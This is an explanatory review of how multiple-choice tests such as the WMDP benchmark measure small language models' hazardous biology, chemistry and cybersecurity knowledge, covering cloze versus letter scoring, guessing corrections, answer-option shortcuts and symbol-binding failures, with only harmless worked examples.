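# Recognition versus free recall in measuring small models' hazardous knowledge

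## How a model can be asked a question, and what hazardous-knowledge tests ask

Small language models have up to about ten billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. They run on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card, and many developers publish them for anyone to download. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer cannot see what they ask it or take it back. Careful developers therefore test a model before release, usually with multiple-choice questions, to check whether it has technical knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems.

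Suppose a small model scores 61% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing would score 25%, the chance level. The developer wants to know what the model could tell a user, but the score is only indirect evidence of that, because the model picked each answer from four that an expert had written. A user with a dangerous question has no such list to give it.

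Recognition is picking the correct answer from a set of candidates, while free recall is producing it from the question alone. Psychologists of memory have long distinguished the two. A person who has studied a list of words can either write down the ones they remember or pick them out of a longer list, and usually does better at picking them out. Educators worried about guessing, because a pupil who knows nothing still gets some questions right by luck. Examiners have corrected for this since 1920, when the first formula for doing so appeared for true-false tests, according to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*.

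Researchers disagree about how to interpret a small model's score on a multiple-choice test. Some think much of the score comes from clues in the answer options, which makes small models look better informed than they are. Others think small models struggle with the format, so the score misses things they know. Still others think an easy-to-run test with known faults is good enough to decide which models deserve a closer look.

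### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence comes from one public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe it as 3,668 four-option questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organization, built it with the data company Scale AI and a consortium that, by the count in the Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*, took in more than twenty universities, consultants and industry partners. (The announcement gives 4,157 questions, the size of the first release.)

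The builders made it for two reasons. First, a 2023 White House executive order had called for work on whether AI could help people develop such weapons, but outside researchers had no test they could use. The large AI companies' own checks were private and covered a few narrow scenarios. Second, the builders wanted a way to measure unlearning, a family of techniques that try to remove chosen knowledge from a model after training. Unlearning researchers need to score models before and after, many times over, and four-option questions can be scored automatically.

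The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity therefore makes up more than half of a pooled score, and Li and colleagues report the three subjects separately. Almost 600 of the cybersecurity questions require the model to review a function in a program or dissect a packet of network data, which is closer to reading comprehension than to remembering a fact. So the contrast between recognition and free recall fits the biology and chemistry questions better.

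A public list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so WMDP measures hazardous knowledge indirectly. Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general textbook material, specialist material that borders on the hazardous, and the hazardous instructions themselves. WMDP's questions come from the middle level and cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues dropped questions that specialists flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts reviewed each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers checked the set against American export controls.

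This procedure left 122 biology questions that the builders judged too sensitive to publish, which they used to test whether the proxy works. Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. That is decent evidence for the choice of topics, but not for the choice of format, because the withheld questions were also multiple choice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that four-option questions may miss hazards that appear only in longer tasks.

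### One question in four formats

A harmless example shows the effect of changing a question's format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, uses a school science question about the main material of the Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

In the **letter format**, the model receives the question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". The tester then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters as the next piece of text. The model scores a point if B, the label on "iron", is the most probable letter, and the probability of the word "iron" itself doesn't count. Li and colleagues scored WMDP this way. In Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a version of the test for software from the UK's AI Security Institute, the model instead writes a reply consisting of a fixed word and a letter, and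 the software scores that reply. A model that writes its own reply can refuse or ramble, and so lose points that it would have kept if the tester had compared the four probabilities.

In the **cloze format**, the model receives the question and "Answer:", but not the options. The tester adds each of the four options after "Answer:" and records the probability the model assigns to it. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. OpenAI's researchers introduced this version for GPT-3 in 2020, because a model trained only to predict the next piece of text has no particular tendency to answer with a letter. The format works badly for options such as "none of the above", which make sense only beside the others.

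In cloze scoring, the tester still supplies the candidate answers, so it differs from free recall even though the model never sees the list. After the question, a model might give "iron" a probability of 4%, "magma" 3%, "basalt" 1% and "quartz" 0.5%. It scores a point because "iron", the correct answer, is the most probable of the four. But the same model might give "molten rock" 10%, and would then be most likely to write that if a user simply asked the question. This wrong answer doesn't affect the score because it wasn't on the list.

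For a **short free answer**, the model receives only the question, slightly reworded because "which of the following" no longer makes sense. It writes a few words, and the tester compares them with the reference answer, "iron". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) formalizes the strictest comparison, exact match. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an exact match requires every token of the reference answer to be the most probable one at its step. "Iron" therefore has to be more probable than everything else in the model's vocabulary, rather than just the three other options in the cloze format.

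Exact match also unfairly rejects answers such as "mostly iron, with some nickel". Biderman and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty of evaluating language models, because people can word the same content in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two wordings agree are themselves language models. Multiple choice avoids the difficulty by fixing the possible answers in advance, which largely explains its popularity. The main alternative for short answers is answer matching, in which a second model checks the reply against the reference answer.

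A **long free answer** comes nearest to what a user would want. The tester might ask what Earth's core consists of and how geologists know. The model writes a paragraph or a page, and a grader checks it against a marking scheme that lists iron with some nickel, a solid inner part and a liquid outer part, and evidence from the way earthquake waves travel. The score is the share of points covered, perhaps with deductions for errors. A model can name iron and then invent the evidence, and only this format would reveal it. The drawback is the grading. Human experts are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong, as Biderman and colleagues note, and model graders also have known flaws.

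### How to score a cloze answer

Cloze scores depend on a choice that papers often leave unstated. Write L(a) for the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to answer a after the question. A model assigns probabilities one token at a time, so L(a) is a sum with one term for each token:

L(a) = ln P(first token) + ln P(second token, given the first) + …

L₀(a) is the same sum when the model sees only the prompt "Answer:", without the question. The common scoring rules are as follows.

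| Rule | Score of answer a | Bias it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log-probability | L(a) | None |
| Per token | L(a) ÷ number of tokens in a | The penalty on long answers |
| Per character | L(a) ÷ number of characters in a | The same penalty, whatever way a model splits text into tokens |
| Against a baseline | L(a) − L₀(a) | The head start of common words and phrases |

Summing log probabilities penalizes long answers because every token with a probability below one adds a negative number to the total. Suppose one option is "iron", a single token with a probability of 5%, and another is "a mixture of iron and nickel", six tokens, of which the first has a probability of 2% and each of the rest 50%. The raw scores are about −3.0 and −7.4, so "iron" scores higher. Dividing each score by the number of tokens leaves "iron" at −3.0 but raises the longer answer to −1.2, which puts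 the longer answer ahead.

Dividing by length can introduce a bias as well as remove one. The later words of a phrase are often easy to guess from the earlier ones, which raises the average for a long answer. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours longer answers. The paper proposes specifying how likely answers of each length are and computing each candidate's probability on that basis, a method that showed less length bias across the benchmarks in the study. Length can affect even a yes-or-no test. Gu and colleagues noticed that some models do slightly better on one when answer scores are divided by the number of characters, only because "yes" has one more letter than "no".

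EleutherAI, the research group behind a widely used testing program, points out a further drawback of dividing by tokens in its technical note *multiple choice normalization*. Two models can give every text the same probability and still get different scores if they split the text into tokens differently. Dividing by characters, or by bytes as EleutherAI's program does, avoids this because those counts don't depend on the model.

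Subtracting the baseline also corrects for how common each option's wording is. "Whirlpool bath" is a rarer phrase than "bathtub", so a model will find it less probable after almost any question. The baseline rule measures how much the question raised the probability of each option, which removes the rare phrase's disadvantage but requires an extra run of the model for each option. A related reason for adjusting the scores is that a model may divide its probability between wordings such as "bath" and "bathtub", so that the listed wording scores lower than the idea would if all its wordings were counted. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that needs testing in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, and they find that moving more probability onto the listed options does not reliably help.

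No single scoring rule works best on every benchmark. When Gu and colleagues ran 15 models through ten benchmarks, subtracting the baseline gave every model its best score on one science test, while dividing by the number of characters gave every model its best score on a sentence-completion test. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, each rule was best for almost half the models. Gu and colleagues chose one rule per benchmark, which lowered scores by about a point or less compared with using the best rule for each model.

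The adjustments make the cloze score less useful for the developer's question because they move it further from what a model would write. Suppose reading the question raises one option's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and another's from one in a hundred to one in ten. The baseline rule ranks the first option higher because its probability rose a thousandfold, but a user who asked the question would get the second a hundred times as often. The rule is therefore reasonable for finding traces of knowledge but misleading for predicting answers. Raw log-probability is the only rule in the table that ranks the options by how likely the model is to produce them word for word.

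### Correcting for guessing

A letter or cloze score also contains luck, and simple algebra takes it out under a strong assumption. Let p be the share of questions that a model gets right and k the share that it knows. Assume that the model always answers correctly when it knows and guesses blindly when it does not. With four options a blind guess succeeds one time in four, so

p = k + (1 − k)/4

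and, solved for k,

k = (p − 0.25)/0.75.

For the developer's 61%, this gives 0.36/0.75, or 48%. On a 100-question test, the model would answer 48 questions from knowledge and guess on the other 52. Of those guesses, 13 would be right, for a total of 61 correct answers.

Examiners usually write the same correction as a penalty. *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988), a teaching text for test designers, describes it as subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the right ones. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, a simulation study of pass-or-fail examinations, gives the standard proportion as 1/(n − 1) for n options. With four options that is a third, and 61 − 39/3 is again 48. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning in language models, calls the formula "normalized accuracy", which can be confusing because other papers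 use that name for cloze scores divided by length.

The correction does less for models than for people. Frary's examinees may leave a question blank, and are told to do so when they would be guessing among all the options. A model scored by its most probable letter leaves nothing blank, so the formula only stretches the scale and doesn't change how models rank. The stretched scale is still easier to read. Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on WMDP's biology questions, 45.8% on chemistry and 44.0% on cybersecurity, and the formula turns these into about 52%, 28% and 25%. It also stretches random error. On the 408 chemistry questions, the standard error of the score grows from about 2.5 points to 3.3.

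The formula's weak point is its assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Specialists in testing have long doubted this assumption when applied to people. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, from 1952, lists factors that undermine it, including partial knowledge, ruling out some options, and favouring certain positions on the page. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption "usually totally implausible" but defended the formula on other grounds.

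The estimate k can be too low or too high. A model that confuses the Earth's core with its mantle may choose "magma" with some confidence, and a model with enough such misconceptions would score below chance and get a negative k. Partial knowledge pushes k up. A model that can always discard two of the four options, but never knows which of the remaining two is right, scores 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers. If a user typed in the same questions without the options, the model would answer correctly only by luck, because it would have nothing to discard.

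## The case that multiple choice overstates what small models can produce

Critics of multiple choice think that it often rewards partial knowledge, and sometimes no knowledge at all. They argue that when the correct answer is listed, a model only has to tell it apart from a few wrong ones, which is easier than producing it. They add that the options often contain cues, such as length, that let a model pick the right answer without the knowledge being tested. If they are right, a small model that scores 61% could give a user much less information than its score implies, and perhaps less than the 48% that remains after correction for guessing.

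### Choosing an answer and producing one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the argument in formal terms. Let Q be a question and S the set of all finite texts a model could write. The correct answers to Q form a subset A of S. If Q asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of, A contains "iron", "mostly iron", "iron with some nickel" and many other wordings. A model that answers freely receives Q, writes a text R, and succeeds if R belongs to A.

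In a multiple-choice test, the model receives a question, one correct answer and several incorrect answers, called distractors. It succeeds if it selects the correct answer, so it does not have to find one among all possible texts, as it would in free recall. Any rule that ranks the correct answer above the distractors is enough, even one that has nothing to do with the question.

Suppose a model has learned only that the Earth's core is metallic, and must choose what the core is made of from basalt, iron, magma and quartz. It picks iron, the right answer, because iron is the only metal listed. Without the options, it might write "nickel" or "lead". A second model that has learned nothing about the core could also get the right answer by picking the option least like the others, since the other three are a rock, molten rock and a mineral. The format helped both models, but only the first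 used knowledge of the subject.

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of the tasks by imagining a perfect solver for each. A perfect verifier can judge whether any single answer is correct, so it can pass any multiple-choice test by checking the options one at a time. A perfect chooser can't verify a single answer, because it relies on a guarantee that one of the options is right. If a question has only one correct answer, a perfect producer can also verify, by producing that answer and comparing. To produce the answer, a verifier might have to check an enormous number of texts before one passed. So for questions with one correct answer, choosing is the easiest task and producing is the hardest.

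Producing a correct answer can be easier than recognizing one when a question has many correct answers. A solver that draws texts at random from S and verifies each one needs |S|/|A| draws on average, so producing gets easier as A grows. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ in structure by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be very hard to check whether two large networks that someone else drew have the same structure. The argument does hold for a question that asks for one specific fact, which is more like the Earth's core example, but it doesn't show how large the gap between recognizing and producing is for a real model.

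Chandak and colleagues measured the gap for a small model on mathematics, where a program can check free answers by fixed rules. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the hardest problems from the MATH collection, once with options and once without. It solved about half of them without options and scored significantly higher with them. The multiple-choice results also matched the rule-based check poorly on individual problems, with agreement of only 0.26 on Scott's π, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In about 85% of the mismatches, the model got the problem right with options but couldn't solve it without them.

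Multiple choice can overstate what a model can produce partly because the options let it catch its own mistakes. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models usually try to work out the answer first, and if their result isn't on the list, they try again or go through the options one by one. Without options, a model gets no such warning. This matters more for calculation than for remembering a fact, so the size of the gap on MATH may not carry over to biology or chemistry. Switching to the cloze format reduced the agreement between the test results and which problems the model could solve to almost nothing (Scott's π fell to 0.07).

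### What the options give away

The simplest way to check whether models use shortcuts on multiple-choice tests is to remove the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave language models a few solved examples, then sets of four options without the question. They tested four models on three benchmarks, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the model did significantly better than always picking the letter that was most often correct. The largest model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

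To test whether the models had memorized the benchmarks, Balepur and colleagues showed them the questions with four blank options, or with the correct answer printed four times, so that only a model that remembered the right letter could do well. Scores stayed close to the baseline. The researchers also had the models judge each option without seeing the other three. This usually lowered the scores, which suggests that the models had been comparing options, as in the odd-one-out rule.

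Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They then tested it on new sets of options, again without the questions. The last column below shows their results after the correction for guessing.

| Test | Chance level | Score from the options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
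| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU draws on exams written for people. To make the test harder, MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra distractors and raised the number of options from four to ten. This cut the chance level from 25% to 10%, but the score from the options alone rose slightly. The added distractors apparently differ from the correct answers in ways that a small model can learn. Attempts to repair a benchmark can fail in a similar way. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag on which models score lower when prompted with only the options. After fine-tuning, however, Qwen3-4B scored higher from the options alone on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag.

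A model that has not been fine-tuned to answer from the options alone may find less of the information they contain. When Chandak and colleagues prompted the ordinary Qwen3-4B with only the options from MMLU-Pro, it scored 23%, more than twice the chance level but well below the 41% reached with fine-tuning. The 23% score is the better guide to what a small model would do in a normal test. The 41% score is a minimum for how much the options give away, since a better classifier might find more patterns.

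### Shortcuts in WMDP's biology questions

The biology part of WMDP has the same flaw. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to find out whether removing texts about a dangerous topic from the training data keeps a model ignorant of it. They needed a test that measured knowledge, so they examined how well someone could score on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions without knowing the subject.

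Always picking the longest option scores 46%. This is a familiar weakness of multiple-choice tests, since writers tend to add detail to the correct option to make it indisputable. When O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write a separate test, they told it to try not to make the correct answer the longest, evidently with this problem in mind.

Three larger models, with 32 billion parameters or more, were also tested on WMDP with only the answer options. Llama 3.3 scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the test questions, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

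All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions (31.8%). If their successes had been unrelated, they would have coincided on about 179 questions (14%), so whatever the models were picking up was concentrated in particular questions. O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 as shortcut questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset.

They tested their own unfiltered model and six other small models on both subsets, this time with the questions included. The last two columns below are again corrected for guessing.

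| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | All, corrected | Robust, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 37% | 24% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0% | 79.5% | 52.4% | 48% | 37% |
| Gemma-3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 52% | 38% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 87.7% | 56.5% | 55% | 42% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 86.7% | 58.3% | 56% | 44% |
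| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 87.2% | 61.4% | 59% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 63% | 53% |

Every model does far better on the shortcut questions. Leaving them out lowers the scores by about 8 to 10 points. For the unfiltered model, the estimated share of answers known falls from 37% to 24%. The ranking of the seven models stays the same.

These results explain why critics regard a small model's headline score as partly a measure of test-taking. The unfiltered model beats the longest-option rule by only seven points, although the rule involves no biology. The model may not have used that rule or any other shortcut, but someone who sees only the 52.8% score can't tell how much of it comes from knowledge of biology and how much from the way people write options. Correcting for guessing doesn't solve this problem, since it would still give the longest-option rule a score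 of 28%.

WMDP's cybersecurity questions may have a similar weakness, though the evidence is thin. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examined 28 of them using Llama-3.1-8B, after an attempt to undo unlearning. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions on which the attempt raised the model's accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, some of the knowledge that appears to have been recovered may be a recovered habit of picking long answers.

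Developers still publish scores for the complete set. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a score of 78.1% on all 1,273 biology questions for a model larger than the small ones discussed here. It uses the score mainly to compare the model with others of similar ability. The unchanged ranking in the table suggests that shortcuts distort such a comparison less than they distort an estimate of what one model knows.

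### Whether models rely on the shortcuts

As Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, the critics' argument has a gap, because a model that can pick the right answer without seeing the question may not use the same method when it sees the question. Similarly, a student who could have guessed correctly by picking the longest option may have known the answer.

The shortcut questions may also be easier than the rest. One question in ARC, a school science benchmark, asks for a fact about penguins and gives four options: they can live in freezing climates, they are fierce competitors, they are among the most beautiful birds, or they make great pets. Anyone who knows a little about penguins can pick the first option without seeing the question, and would also find the full question easy. If many of the 405 shortcut questions are like this, the unfiltered model would do better on them than on the rest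 even if it never used a shortcut.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models help separate these explanations. They had the same design and amount of training as the unfiltered model, but the researchers removed documents from their training data that a keyword list, in some cases combined with a classifier, had linked to hazardous biology. The strictly filtered model scored 49.1% on the shortcut questions and 34.7% on the robust ones. A model with a looser filter in the last stage of training scored 56.8% and 33.9%. So models trained on little text about the subject still scored about twice the chance level on the shortcut questions. On the full set, more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over blind guessing remained after filtering.

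This supports the critics, but it doesn't prove that shortcuts produced the remaining score. General biology can help with many questions, and the filters may have missed some relevant texts. The same results also provide evidence against the critics, because filtering lowered the score by 17 to 24 points on shortcut questions but by only about 9 on robust ones. If the unfiltered model had answered the shortcut questions mainly from cues in the options, removing biology texts shouldn't have hurt it most there. Much of its 73.3% must therefore come from what it had read.

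A failed experiment in the same study suggests that test-taking skill can raise scores. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false texts about hazardous biology to the training data, expecting their models to learn even less, but the models' measured knowledge often went up. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models more familiar with biology vocabulary, which helped them exploit patterns in the tests. This explanation is speculative, but the models are unlikely to have learned correct facts from false texts.

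A cleaner test keeps the options fixed and changes the question. Suppose one question asks for the main material of the Earth's core, another asks for the rock that makes up most of the ocean floor, and both offer "iron" and "basalt". A model that uses only the options will give the same answer to both questions and get one right, so it can't score above 50% over many such pairs.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a test of this kind with 820 questions. They searched six collections of science and everyday-reasoning questions for pairs in which each question's correct answer closely resembled a wrong option in the other. Twelve models took both the original test and the new one. Any model that ranked high because of shortcuts should have ranked lower on the new test, but none dropped markedly. Kendall's τ between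 the two rankings was about 0.9, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

This is good evidence that the models used the questions and that shortcuts did not determine their ranking. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because the ranking would have stayed the same if shortcuts had added ten points to every model's original score. The questions were also about everyday matters, where even a small model has plenty of knowledge. A model with little knowledge of specialist biology is more likely to rely on the answer options.

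### Shallow cues and intelligent guesses

Answering correctly without seeing the question can also take some skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, asked 12 large models to reason in writing before choosing from options alone. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, one model guessed that the question asked which is a renewable resource, and chose trees. Other strategies included recalling facts about each option and discarding false statements. Some were as shallow as the critics fear, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number.

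When a model tried to guess the missing question and chose the correct answer, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it chose a wrong answer. The models' written reasoning may not faithfully record how they reached their answers, although it passed several standard checks. If the reasoning is roughly accurate, the score from options alone exaggerates how much models depend on shallow cues.

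*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to define shortcuts more strictly. It counted a question as having a shortcut only if strong models found the answer from the options alone and guessed a different question from the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this cut the share of questions counted as having shortcuts from 83% to 6%. Ten models then answered the full questions from 12 benchmarks. Averaged across the benchmarks, their accuracy was 73% on questions with shortcuts and 77% on the others, so the shortcuts gave no visible advantage.

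On WMDP's biology questions, by contrast, the unfiltered model was 30 points better on shortcut questions. This difference may be partly due to how each study defined a shortcut. O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask their three models to guess the missing questions, so their 405 shortcut questions probably include some that the models answered from knowledge of biology. The BenchMarker comparison is also inconclusive. Its questions with shortcuts may be harder than the rest, in which case a shortcut could raise the score and still leave it below average. Most of the ten models in that study were also far more capable than a small model, so they needed shortcuts less.

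Small models may be worse at intelligent guessing. In their 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues gave models only the answer options and asked them to write the missing question and then answer it. For each model, they examined 50 cases in which it chose the correct option. In 86% of its cases, Llama-2 70B had written a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions matched the original. For Phi-2, a small model with 2.7 billion parameters, the figures were 56% and 18%. Reconstructing the question therefore explains less of the small model's success. However, small models also succeeded less often, as the score from options alone rose with size among Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

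The distinction between shallow and intelligent strategies matters less to a developer who wants to know what a model could tell a user than to someone judging the quality of a test. Recognizing that trees are renewable takes knowledge, and a model that can do it might well answer a direct question about renewable resources. But checking a fact about a listed option is easier than thinking of the option, so the score includes help from the list even when the model reasons well.

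The robust subset contains the 868 questions that at least one of the three larger models got wrong when shown only the answer options. Going by the published figures, those models would still score between 27% and 34% on these questions from the options alone, so some cues remain. Removing the shortcut questions probably also removed many easy ones that the small models could answer from knowledge. The unfiltered model's score of 43.2% therefore comes from a harder test with fewer shortcuts, and it could be above or below the share of all 1,273 answers that the model could produce. The robust questions also still list the correct answer, so a model can get them right with only partial knowledge, the biological equivalent of knowing only that the Earth's core is metallic.

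## The case that multiple choice understates what small models know

A multiple-choice score can also be too low. In the letter format, a model has to reply with the label of an option instead of the option itself, and some small models do this badly. Such a model may know that the Earth's core is mainly iron and still pick a letter almost at random. It then scores about 25% whatever it knows, and a developer who trusts the score will think it ignorant. On a test of hazardous knowledge, underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, because the developer might release a model that needed further testing.

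How often this happens depends on a model's training. A base model has only learned to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable replies, sometimes including multiple-choice questions. The strongest evidence that multiple choice understates knowledge comes from base models, but someone who wants a small model to answer questions would normally download an instruction-tuned one.

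### Choosing an answer and finding its letter

To answer "B", a model has to choose iron and also link iron to the letter beside it. Researchers call this linking "symbol binding".

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for the two steps in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both small instruction-tuned models. At each of its layers, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Wong and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one fact from those numbers. They used 2,365 school science questions from the benchmark ARC-Easy, plus 100 artificial questions that need no knowledge. One of these is about the colour of an object already described as white.

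Probes could detect the winning option in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce a letter, they could detect the choice reliably only in the later layers.

To test whether the probes were detecting a letter or a position in the list, Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels but left the options in order, so that iron, for example, would stay second while its label changed from B to D. At the line break, the probes could still identify the chosen option's position but not its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, they could identify the letter but no longer the position. The models apparently select an option by its position as soon as they have processed the list, and convert that position into a letter later. Experiments that altered the numbers inside the models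 also supported this account.

Both models are competent at multiple choice, so the study shows that binding is a separate step but not that weaker models fail at it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a failure in *Steerable by Design*, their report on training MANCELLE-3B, an instruction-tuned model with three billion parameters. When they told earlier versions to reply with a single letter, the models wrote a paragraph that contained the correct answer in words.

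The researchers added 36,000 training examples to train only binding, which is matching an answer to its label. One example lists four labelled sentences about how a man feels about someone called Rupert, quotes one of them and asks for its label. A model needs no outside knowledge to answer. The researchers observed the failure while developing a model, not in an experiment, but their report describes a small model that had the right answers and could not give them in the form a test requires.

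How many points such a model loses depends on the scoring method. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP, can help a model that tends to write a paragraph instead of a letter, but it can't help one that has failed to link iron to the letter B.

### The same questions in letter and cloze format

The original evidence for this view comes from 2024, when Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on ten benchmarks in both formats. Each question came after five solved examples. The table shows results for nine of the models on ARC's two sets of school science questions.

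| Base model | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, cloze | ARC-Easy, letter | ARC-Easy, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.1% | 31.4% | 24.0% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6% | 44.6% | 24.9% | 72.6% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6% | 47.3% | 69.6% | 75.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2% | 46.4% | 27.0% | 78.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2% | 49.7% | 25.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6% | 54.2% | 70.6% | 84.0% |
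| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9% | 51.2% | 83.6% | 81.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3% | 57.1% | 92.4% | 86.6% |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 97.7% | 89.6% |

On ARC-Challenge, eight of the 15 models scored between 24.1% and 28.1% in the letter format, which is close to chance, and between 31.4% and 49.7% in the cloze format. The gap was larger on the easier questions, where Falcon-7B scored 25.3% by letter and 80.6% by cloze. Corrected for guessing, its letter score implies that it knew 0.4% of the answers, while its cloze score implies 74%.

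Gu and colleagues describe these eight as the weakest of the 15, which is right except that StableLM2-1.6B has a lower average across the ten benchmarks than three of the eight. It is also much smaller than most of them, yet it scored 50.6% by letter. How well a model answers by letter therefore doesn't simply follow from its size or general ability.

The same pattern appears in two versions of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo-7B and the later OLMo-7B-0424. On MMLU, the letter score rose from 28.3% for the older version to 54.4% for the newer one, and the institute announced a 24-point improvement on that benchmark. In the cloze format, the score rose only from 40.5% to 42.4%. The cloze scores suggest that much of what the new version had learned was how to answer with letters. It may still have learned more about the subjects tested than the cloze scores suggest, since these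 tend to level off as models improve.

Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze score was already above chance. The letter score then rose above the cloze score, which levelled off. A developer who tested an early checkpoint only by letter would have found no evidence of the model's knowledge.

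For strong models, the order reverses. Llama3-70B got 93.7% of the ARC-Challenge questions right by letter and 69.0% by cloze. Many questions require comparing the options, which cloze scoring rules out, so the cloze score can't be treated as the true measure of knowledge when judging the letter score. Each format can miss knowledge that the other reveals, which is why Gu and colleagues recommend running both and keeping the better result.

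Some of the weak models' lead in cloze format might also come from wording, if correct options read more naturally than wrong ones. That is unlikely to explain all of an 80.6% score. But cloze scoring measures recognition, so Falcon-7B's result doesn't show that the model would have written the right answers on its own.

### What a score near chance can hide

A score near 25% can hide some knowledge even when a model handles letters perfectly, because guesses vary. On a test with n four-option questions, the score of a blind guesser has a standard error of

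√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

and about 95% of blind guessers land within 1.96 standard errors of 25%. For WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the standard error is 1.2 points and the band runs from 22.6% to 27.4%. For the 408 chemistry questions, it runs from 20.8% to 29.2%.

A model that knows 38 of the biology answers and guesses the other 1,235 would get about 347 right on average, or 27.2%, which is inside the band. It would have to know about 74 answers for its score to be above the band 95% of the time. On the chemistry questions, a model that knows 22 answers and guesses the rest would average 29.0% and look as if it were guessing on every question.

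Failures of binding can hide much more. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and links the answer to the right letter in a share b of those cases. Otherwise, it picks a letter at random. Its expected score is

p = kb + (1 − kb)/4

and the correction for guessing returns kb, not k. A model that knows 60% of the chemistry answers, about 245 of them, but binds only 9% of those would also average 29.0%. Its score would look the same as that of the model that knows 22 answers.

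Real binding failures are often less random than this. Gu and colleagues note that some models, especially weaker ones, strongly prefer one label. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answers B scores 25% whatever it knows. Readers can easily spot this fault if the tester publishes how often the model chose each letter, but they can't detect it from the score alone.

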